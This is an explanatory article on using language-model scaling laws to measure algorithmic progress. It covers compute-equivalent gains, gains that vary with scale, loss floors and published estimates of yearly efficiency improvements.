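# Scaling laws as a measure of algorithmic progress, and the software efficiency gains they miss

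## What a scaling law is and how an efficiency gain appears on it

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers train models of increasing size with the same method and fit a curve to the results. For language models, these curves are smooth over many orders of magnitude, and developers extrapolate them to choose the size of an expensive model before training it. Researchers who study the pace of AI progress use the curves to compare training methods. A newer method with a better curve needs less computation to reach the same performance, and researchers can track the size of that reduction over the years.

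### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many positions, so a lower loss means better predictions. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is easier to interpret. A loss of 4.7 is a perplexity of about 110, which is what a model would score if it always split its probability equally among 110 tokens, including the correct one.

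Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model (N); the number of tokens in the training data (D); and the training compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated C from the other two in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, they counted about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. This count leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long contexts, which was a small share of the total in the models they studied.

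### The law and its constants

The form of the law that matters most for measuring progress has one input, compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. It is above zero because most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probabilities among them. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The prefactor A sets how high the curve lies, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−α), whatever the starting point on the curve.

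Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

Its slope is −α and its height depends on A. Without the subtraction the line bends and flattens as it nears the floor.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. At 10^16 FLOP, these values give a reducible loss of 2.80 and a total loss of 4.70. The prefactor A has no physical meaning by itself, since 86.2 is the reducible loss that the formula gives for a model trained with a single operation. It also depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which is why Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the corresponding constants in their own fits have no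 "fundamental meaning". Prefactors are worth comparing only between models tested on the same text, tokenized in the same way.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had fitted a simpler law, a pure power of compute with an exponent of about 0.050 and no floor. They knew that the entropy of natural language is not zero, but they saw no sign that their models were getting close to it. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and put the floor in. Their formula has a separate term for each way in which a model can fall short:

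L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^a + A₂/D^b

The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Each compute budget has a best split between parameters and text. When compute is split this way, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, ab/(a + b), so the two-input law reduces to the one-input law above. With the published values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.154.

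These constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and values of a and b that imply a compute exponent of 0.178. The original optimizer had stopped before it reached the best fit, and rounding the published constants added to the error. The floor, E, also differs between collections of text.

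An exponent from a fit with a loss floor also cannot be compared directly with one from a fit without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and notes that one of them applies only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. A pure power law fitted to the same data gives an exponent of about 0.05, in line with the other pure power-law fits.

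### One curve for each recipe

Every point on a scaling curve comes from the same training recipe: the architecture, the optimizer that updates the parameters, the learning-rate schedule that sets how large the updates are, and the split of compute between model size and data. A different recipe has a different curve. The best-known example changed only the split. Kaplan and colleagues' fit implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a large range of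 tests.

Poor tuning can also move a curve. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that a recipe whose settings scale badly with size yields a worse scaling law. They therefore tuned each architecture separately before comparing them, because a gap between curves might otherwise reflect only a difference in tuning.

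A single fit, however good, therefore cannot measure progress in software. Its exponent describes how quickly performance improves as compute grows while the method stays fixed. Measuring an improvement in the method requires two curves, one for the old method and one for the new.

### The gap between two curves

When the old and new methods' curves are plotted with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical, the more useful comparison between them is horizontal. The compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it, is the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. A vertical comparison, which measures how much lower the loss is at a given compute budget, is harder to interpret because a fall of 0.1 in loss has no obvious value and is not the same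 achievement near the floor as far above it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for a slightly different purpose, which was to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. These techniques had been scored on tests with incompatible units. The procedure is to measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, add the technique, measure again, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would have needed to match the new score. The gain is C′/C. Performance doesn't have to be measured by loss, though loss has a well-studied curve from which to read C′.

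When the two curves share a floor and an exponent and differ only in their prefactors, the algebra is short. The old recipe reaches a loss L at compute (A_old/(L − E))^(1/α), the new one at (A_new/(L − E))^(1/α), and the ratio is

gain = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

The loss cancels, so the saving is the same factor at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives such a constant multiplier for two architectures under the explicit hypothesis that they share the same exponent. If the exponents differ, the lines are not parallel and the gain changes with scale.

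Effective compute expresses an efficiency gain in units of compute. It is a run's training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its method over an older one, which must be stated for the number to have a fixed meaning. A run of 10^22 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the old one has an effective compute of 10^23 FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed to do as well. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, draws the same idea as a leftward shift of the curve and warns that showing the old and new curves as parallel lines is a simplification. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to earlier studies of image recognition.

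### What a tenfold saving looks like

Take a new method that needs ten times less compute than the old one at every scale. A run with compute C now does as well as an old run with 10C, so the new curve is

L(10C) = E + A·(10C)^(−α) = E + A·10^(−α)·C^(−α)

The prefactor changes from A to A·10^(−α), while the floor and the exponent stay the same. On the logarithmic plot, the line moves left by a factor of ten, which is equivalent to moving down by only α times that distance.

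Gundlach and colleagues measured α = 0.093 for their modern Transformer. At that value, 10^(−α) is 0.81, so the reducible loss falls by about 19%. At 10^16 FLOP, it drops from 2.80 to 2.26, and the total loss drops from 4.70 to 4.16. With α = 0.05, the reducible loss falls by about 11%. The table gives the same calculation for the published exponents, along with the compute needed to halve the reducible loss without changing the method.

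| Fit | Floor E | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from a tenfold saving | Extra compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.9 | 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 30% | about 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% | about 50× |

The top two rows differ less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law has no floor, so their 11% is a share of the whole loss. The drop from 4.70 to 4.16 is also about 11% of the whole loss.

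A large saving in compute therefore appears as a small drop in loss, and the drop gets smaller as models improve. For a model whose loss is half a unit above a floor of 1.9, the same tenfold saving at α = 0.093 lowers the total loss from 2.40 to 2.30, or 4%. Real improvements are usually much smaller than tenfold. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, a recent optimizer, gave a 40% gain in compute efficiency over the standard AdamW across scales. If that means a factor of 1.4, it lowers the reducible loss by 3%, which is 0.015 for a model half a unit above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varied by roughly 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Their models and data were different, so the comparison is loose, but random variation could plausibly hide a gain equivalent to 40% more compute in a single pair of runs. Researchers need repeated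 runs or whole scaling curves to detect it.

Because the exponent α is small, modest errors in the loss, or in its assumed floor, become large errors in the compute-equivalent gain. Converting a difference in loss into that gain means raising a ratio to the power 1/α, which is nearly 11 for α = 0.093 and 20 for α = 0.05.

### Compute or software?

In a laboratory, the two recipes can run side by side on the same data. Released models don't allow this comparison, because developers gave each new model both more compute and better methods than the last, and an observer sees only the combined result. Suppose a new model's reducible loss is 19% below its predecessor's, and α is 0.093. Ten times the compute with the old method would produce that fall, as would a tenfold efficiency gain with the same compute, or twice the compute with a fivefold efficiency gain. The loss determines only the product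 of compute and efficiency, which is called effective compute. To separate the two, one has to know the training compute from another source and attribute the remainder to software.

Ho and colleagues asked how much of the recent progress in language models came from better algorithms and how much from larger models and datasets. Their estimate can include only software gains that change a model's loss for a given number of operations. Better training code, for example, can keep a chip closer to its peak speed, so that the same run finishes sooner and costs less. The operation count and the loss stay the same, so this saving does not appear on a graph of loss against training compute.

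## Gains that are equal at every scale and gains that grow with it

Some methods save the same share of compute at every scale, while others save little in a small run and a great deal in a large one. Methods of the second kind make it harder to split a model's progress between compute and software. The claim that such a method is ten times as efficient means little without the amount of compute at which it holds.

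Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method trains a model with compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C). A single reported number, such as "ten times", is the value of this function at one C. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 newsletter post from the research organization Forethought, compares two imaginary methods that both halve the necessary compute at about 10^15 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, one still halves it, while the other reduces it by a factor of a thousand.

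### Parallel and diverging lines

A gain is uniform if f(C) has the same value g at every scale. A uniform gain of any size, like the tenfold saving in the earlier example, multiplies the prefactor by g^(−α) and leaves the exponent unchanged.

Now let the old method have exponent α1 and the new one a larger exponent α2, with the same floor. Write C′ for the compute that the new method needs to match the old method at C:

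A_old·C^(−α1) = A_new·C′^(−α2)

C′ = (A_new/A_old)^(1/α2)·C^(α1/α2)

f(C) = C/C′ = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α2)·C^(1 − α1/α2)

The gain is proportional to C^(1 − α1/α2). When α1 and α2 are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is constant, as it is for two parallel lines.

If α1 = 0.08 and α2 = 0.10, the power is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and a millionfold rise multiplies it by about 16. Small errors in the exponents matter over such a range. If α2 were 0.095, the millionfold rise would multiply the gain by about 9, and if it were 0.105, by about 27.

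C in this formula is the old method's budget. To find a new model's effective compute, we start from the new method's budget instead. For the same two lines, the gain then grows faster, in proportion to that budget raised to the power α2/α1 − 1, or 0.25. A millionfold increase in the budget multiplies the gain by about 32.

How fast the gain grows with compute also depends on which older method the new one is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network, with two older methods. Against the LSTM, the recurrent network common in language models before the Transformer, the gain grows by about 63% a year as compute rises. Against an ordinary Transformer, they take the gain to be a constant 2-fold, based on their reading of earlier studies. That constant is open to doubt, because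 Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, with 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20 in the other.

### Worse at small scale, better at large

Two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. If C* is the compute at which both methods reach the same loss, the formula above becomes

f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 − α1/α2)

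Below C* the gain is less than one, so the new method needs more compute than the old one to match its performance. If the exponents are again 0.08 and 0.10 and the lines cross at 10^18 FLOP, the new method needs four times as much compute to match an old run of 10^15 FLOP, but only a sixteenth as much to match one of 10^24 FLOP.

A researcher who tried the method only at 10^15 FLOP would probably discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for methods that nobody has yet scaled up. The Transformer is a partial precedent. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale, and Gundlach and colleagues fitted a larger exponent to the Transformer than to the LSTM (0.093 against 0.067).

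A gain can also shrink as compute grows, if the new method has a smaller exponent than the old one. Forethought gives the example of data filtering, which means removing poor text before training. In one study, filtering helped small runs, but the benefit declined with compute until it was best not to filter at all.

### A lower floor

So far the old and new methods have shared the same irreducible loss. If the new method lowers the floor by an amount δ and keeps the old prefactor and exponent, the gain is

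f(C) = (1 + δ/R(C))^(1/α)

where R(C) is the old method's reducible loss, A·C^(−α). As R shrinks, the gain grows without limit. With Gundlach and colleagues' constants for the modern Transformer (A = 86.2, α = 0.093), a floor of 1.8 in place of 1.9 gives a gain of 1.5 at 10^16 FLOP, 3.7 at 10^22 and 17 at 10^26. The exponents are identical throughout. For any loss between 1.8 and 1.9, the gain has no value at all, because no amount of compute brings the old method there. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as an edge case of their definition: where a method plateaus, f may be undefined.

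Whether a training method can lower the floor depends on what the floor consists of. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as the entropy of the text, which should be the same for every model. They fitted an LSTM, an early-style Transformer and a modern one separately and got a floor close to 1.9 each time, which supports that view over the range they tested.

But a fitted floor can contain more than entropy. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) include mislabeled examples and other causes of imperfect generalization in the lower bound. They also show that limiting model size produces a plateau. Their speech-recognition model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and a version with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours. A method that lets the model grow would therefore reach losses that a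 method with a fixed model size never could, even though the speech and its entropy are the same.

### From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues proposed different rules for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. A developer can switch from the first rule to the second while keeping the same architecture, optimizer and data. The switch doesn't change the two exponents that relate loss to parameters and tokens, but the gain from switching still changes with scale.

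Gundlach and colleagues derive this gain by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is true and working out the loss of a developer who follows Kaplan's rule. Under that rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Substituting these into the formula gives a reducible loss of

28,738·C^(−0.248) + 20.3·C^(−0.0756)

The term in C^(−0.248) is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the term in C^(−0.0756) is the extra loss from limited text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, both terms shrink as C^(−0.154). The two rules nearly agree at around 10^19 FLOP. Kaplan's rule makes models too small well below that point and too large for their training text well above it. The gain therefore falls and then rises as compute grows, reaching 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assign to 2023.

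At very large scale, the text penalty dominates, and the loss falls half as fast under Kaplan's rule as under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. An analyst who fitted a straight line to large runs of each type would report two different exponents, even though the underlying law is the same.

Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss achievable under Kaplan's law, then the compute needed to reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The gain rose from 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

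The two estimates differ at PaLM's scale. PaLM was trained on about 780 billion tokens, or 1.44 per parameter, which implies roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that budget, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 26. Putting PaLM's actual size into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a gain of a little under 4, in line with Ho and colleagues. The estimates differ because Gundlach and colleagues' formula assumes that developers followed a particular version of Kaplan's rule exactly. Under that rule, PaLM's compute would have gone to a much larger model, with more than 2 trillion parameters, trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rule many developers followed. Their formula, applied literally, probably overstates what the largest models gained from the change.

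The table compares three gains that vary with scale. The first column of gains uses exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, with curves that cross at 10^18 FLOP. The second shows the gain from lowering the floor from 1.9 to 1.8, and the third uses Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the change of balance.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Larger exponent | Lower floor | Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|---|---|
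| 10^16 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 16 | 7.0 | 18 |

Someone who tested only at 10^22 FLOP would measure gains between 3 and 7 but could not tell whether any of them was the same at every scale. They would need to test at least one more scale, preferably one far from the first.

### What the exponent leaves out

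A uniform gain changes only the prefactor, so anyone who judges progress by the exponent will miss it, however large it is. This is the first limitation of scaling laws as a measure of software progress, and it appeared in one of the earliest large studies of the subject.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They plotted error against the amount of training data, not compute, and chose the best model size for each amount. In word-level language modeling, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a different recurrent design, had nearly identical exponents of about 0.066. Two different speech-recognition systems shared an exponent of about 0.30. In character-level language modeling, the exponent was 0.094 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 0.095 with Adam, a newer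 optimizer. Adam mainly moved the curve down, by about 5%. Hestness and colleagues concluded that improvements in architecture "only shift learning curves down", and reported that they had yet to find anything that affected the exponent.

With an exponent of 0.095, even a 5% shift is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much data. It may not save compute, because the best models trained with Adam had about 8 to 11 times as many parameters, and each example takes more compute to process in a larger model. The exponent can stay the same even when one kind of efficiency improves a lot and another gets worse.

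Hestness and colleagues also concluded that researchers could search for better architectures on small datasets, since the relative advantage should persist on large ones. That advice is sound for uniform gains, but researchers who followed it would underestimate the benefit of a method with a larger exponent. If that method started out worse on small datasets, they would reject it even though it would be better on large ones.

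There is some theoretical reason to expect exponents to resist improvement. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) builds a deliberately simple model of learning in which the exponent comes from the data. The model assumes that item frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law in an item's rank, so some items are much more common than others. If z is the Zipf exponent, the error falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent z/(1 + z). On this account, a learner needs more and more data because what it has not yet seen is increasingly rare, and a better optimizer would not change that. However, the paper calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning and leaves open whether the relation holds outside it, so it does not show that the data determines the exponents of language models.

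### A constant that keeps falling

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, cites the unchanged exponent as part of a broader argument that AI scales badly. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) starts from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

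Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year, while better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by about three each year. Effective compute therefore grows about twelvefold a year. But he thinks the algorithmic work has only lowered "the constant out the front", without improving how quality scales with resources. He compares this to repeatedly lowering the constant for a problem whose running time grows exponentially with its size, which computer scientists see as little progress.

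The millionfold figure comes from a fit with no floor, and fits with a floor give far smaller multiples for halving the reducible loss. Ord considers Hoffmann and colleagues' results worse, because their curve of loss against compute flattens on a logarithmic plot. But much of that flattening occurs because the loss is approaching its floor, the entropy of text, and a method isn't inefficient just because it can't get below that. In every fit, though, each further reduction in loss takes many times more compute than the last.

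The comparison with computer science is weaker. A constant factor matters little there because it is usually a one-time saving, which a sufficiently large problem will outgrow. But repeated savings compound, and a factor of three every year becomes 243 in five years and about 59,000 in ten. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which naively extrapolates to a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. If the time to solve a problem doubles with each unit of size and the constant halves every eight months, the largest problem that a fixed computer can solve in a day grows by one unit every eight months for as long as the improvements continue, just as it would if the computer's speed doubled that often instead.

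Ord's own figures show how much the constant contributes. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, fourfold annual growth in compute alone would take ten years to halve the loss, while twelvefold annual growth in effective compute would take about five and a half. The software's exponent is the same in both cases, so measuring only the exponent would miss the difference.

Unlike a uniform gain, the gain from a larger exponent keeps growing with compute even after researchers stop finding improvements. That growth can be slow, however. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain reaches 100 only when the old method's compute is ten billion times larger than at the crossing point, whereas a uniform hundredfold gain is available immediately at every scale. Ord is right that a better exponent would be a different and potentially much more valuable kind of advance, and he acknowledges that someone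 may yet discover an architecture with far stronger returns to scale.

His claim that algorithms have so far changed only the constant is harder to establish. The threefold rate he uses is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose main model assumes a uniform gain. In it, each year multiplies a model's effective parameters and effective data by fixed factors, while the exponents stay the same. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents differed or changed over time. These predicted the losses of models held out of the fit almost as well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91 for the main model.

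## Estimating algorithmic progress from models of many years

Like most such figures, the threefold yearly rate that Ord uses comes from models that different developers trained over many years. Researchers have used three main methods to estimate how much software contributed to these models' performance.

The most direct way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a score and find the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. Another way is to add the date to a scaling law as a variable and fit the law to all the models at once. The most recent approach combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, then removes the part of each model's capability that its compute explains. Published estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

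### Less compute for the same score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute image recognition networks needed to reach a fixed score. The score came from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained later networks from public code and noted when each one matched that score. They calculated the compute for each network by multiplying the number of operations per training image, the number of images in the collection, and the number of passes through the collection (epochs) that the network needed.

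The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, or improving about 1.7-fold a year. The original Moore's law, a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per epoch.

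The 44-fold gain depends on some details that have little to do with algorithmic progress. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later networks. Before that change, many of them reached AlexNet's score at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. The smoothing often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, though it made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

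The estimated rate also depends on the task and score chosen. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate at a harder ImageNet score of 92.9%, but faster rates in Go, Dota and machine translation. In translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, which is nearly 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the choice of score can bias the estimate. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so the software gain looks small. For a hard score, they might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

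Another limitation of a fixed score is that somebody must have reached it with the old method. Nobody trained a 2012-style network large enough to match the best networks of 2019. Hernandez and Brown point out that scaling laws offer a way around this. Researchers can train the old method at affordable sizes and extrapolate its curve to estimate how much compute it would have needed to reach the score, even if the actual run would be prohibitively expensive.

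They also estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain. But they measured the efficiency gain at AlexNet's score and modest scale of compute. The estimate is right only if the gain is the same for experiments that use vastly more compute.

### Catching up with recent models

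MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Scher, applies the fixed-score method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and performance from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute over time gives the yearly rate for that level.

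The median over the levels is a 16-fold reduction a year. A mean with Scher's subjective weights is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. Before this analysis, Scher had expected about 3-fold.

However, the estimates vary greatly between levels. At 50 points the compute fell 2-fold a year, and at 45 points it fell about 30,000-fold a year. The 45-point rate is extrapolated from a steep decline across six models released within seven months of 2025, beginning with xAI's Grok 3. Without that level, the mean using Scher's weights drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold a year.

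One commenter objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily improve on them. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that they drove the result. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer reasoning models use more compute while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. All three make the measured rate too high. Even so, the commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low, and offered a forecast for one score that implied a 13-fold drop in the year to September 2026. Scher expected about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.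 The median seems the safest of these figures to quote, because it hardly depends on the 45-point level.

Scher calls this "catch-up" progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much further the largest training runs get because of better algorithms. Catch-up can be faster, since followers know the goal is attainable and can train small models on the output of large ones. But frontier progress could be faster if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, because an old method would then need an enormous amount of compute to match a new one.

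If every algorithmic gain reduces the compute needed by the same factor at all scales, a reduction measured at a score that older models reached also applies to the newest models. But if a gain grows with compute, that measurement underestimates it for the newest models.

### Adding the year to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to all their models, so they did not have to choose a single score. They gathered more than 400 language models evaluated on three standard text collections (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). For about 231 of these, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training data size. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper.

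They started with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and replaced parameters and data with "effective" quantities that grow with time. If t is the number of years since a reference date,

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t)

D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t)

The rates g_N and g_D describe how fast better methods stretch each parameter and each token. In the formula for the loss, this gives

L = E + (A₁/N^a)·e^(−a·g_N·t) + (A₂/D^b)·e^(−b·g_D·t)

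Every year therefore shrinks each penalty by a fixed percentage, whatever the size of the model. Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute is

C_eff = C·e^((g_N + g_D)·t)

and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

In the published fit, a = 0.068 and a·g_N = 0.004, so g_N is about 0.06. Similarly, b = 0.040 and b·g_D = 0.036, so g_D is 0.9. The two rates sum to 0.96, which gives a halving time of ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The median halving time over repeated fits to resampled data is 8.4 months.

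Nearly all of the measured progress in this example is in the use of data. That split isn't reliable, because neither of the two yearly coefficients is statistically significantly different from zero. When one is higher in a resampled fit, the other is lower, so the fits estimate their sum more precisely than either coefficient. The formula also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text, since both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

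The main fit has no floor (E = 0), because the data constrained it poorly. Adding one moved the halving time only to 8.8 months, even though a floor substantially changes the exponents of other scaling laws. The definition of training data mattered more. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model saw, including repeats, and dropped models with an unknown number of epochs, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 20.9. Keeping those models and assuming a single epoch for them raised it to 9.1 months.

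Differences in how researchers evaluate perplexity are another source of error. This model estimates that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing some quirks of WikiText-103's formatting can have an effect of the same size, and switching from whole words to word fragments lowered perplexity by about 30% in one earlier language model. Ho and colleagues expect most of these differences to act as noise. These differences would bias the estimated rate of progress only if evaluation practices had drifted steadily in one direction over the years. That is harder to rule out for the move to word fragments, which happened once, at about the time of the first GPT models.

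### Eight months, give or take

The March 2024 version of the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

The version that appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a faster central estimate and a wider overall range. Ho and colleagues now got a halving time of 6.1 months from their preferred formula, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the results of nearly all their formulas gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. In the abstract, they round this to their best-known figure, a halving "approximately every 8 months", with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. They are skeptical of the fast end, where compute requirements would fall more than 60-fold a year.

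Because the rate compounds, the wide interval produces very different totals. The 22,000-fold total starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the collection with known training compute dates from that year, and it corresponds to a halving every 7.5 months. Over the same nine years, a halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, every 22 months only 30-fold, and every 2 months an absurd total of about 18 quadrillion.

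Ho and colleagues observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also say their work offers no compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern technique could match a much larger one. Multiplying a yearly factor over nine years does not account for gains that change with scale.

The same formula can estimate the gain from a single innovation. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues added one constant that lowers both penalties for Transformers, and found that the architecture cuts the reducible loss by 4.6%. This is equivalent to a 7.2-fold saving in compute at 10^25 FLOP (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) and a 6.6-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP. A single constant lets the estimated saving vary little with scale, so the closeness of these two figures isn't evidence that the Transformer's actual gain is similar across scales.

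### Letting the exponents change

The main formula applies the same multiplier, e^((g_N + g_D)·t), to a budget of any size. Some of the alternatives with varying exponents did better than others in the tests.

Ho and colleagues compared 15 formulas, each with six settings of a penalty on large coefficients. To test them, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. The main formula had a mean squared error of 0.0486. One that gave Transformers and other architectures different exponents did slightly worse, at 0.0501. A formula with both a uniform yearly gain and exponents that change over time also had an error of 0.0486. But when progress came only from changing exponents, the error was 0.0630, hardly better than the 0.0631 of a formula with no algorithmic progress.

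Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed very little to progress. Most of the estimated progress in the tied formula also came from the uniform part.

This is some evidence for uniform gains, but the test was narrow. The exponents-only formula forces the curves of all years to meet at the smallest model size and smallest dataset in the collection, which rules out any improvement at that point. Its failure therefore shows mainly that small models improved too, and doesn't show that large models improved by the same factor.

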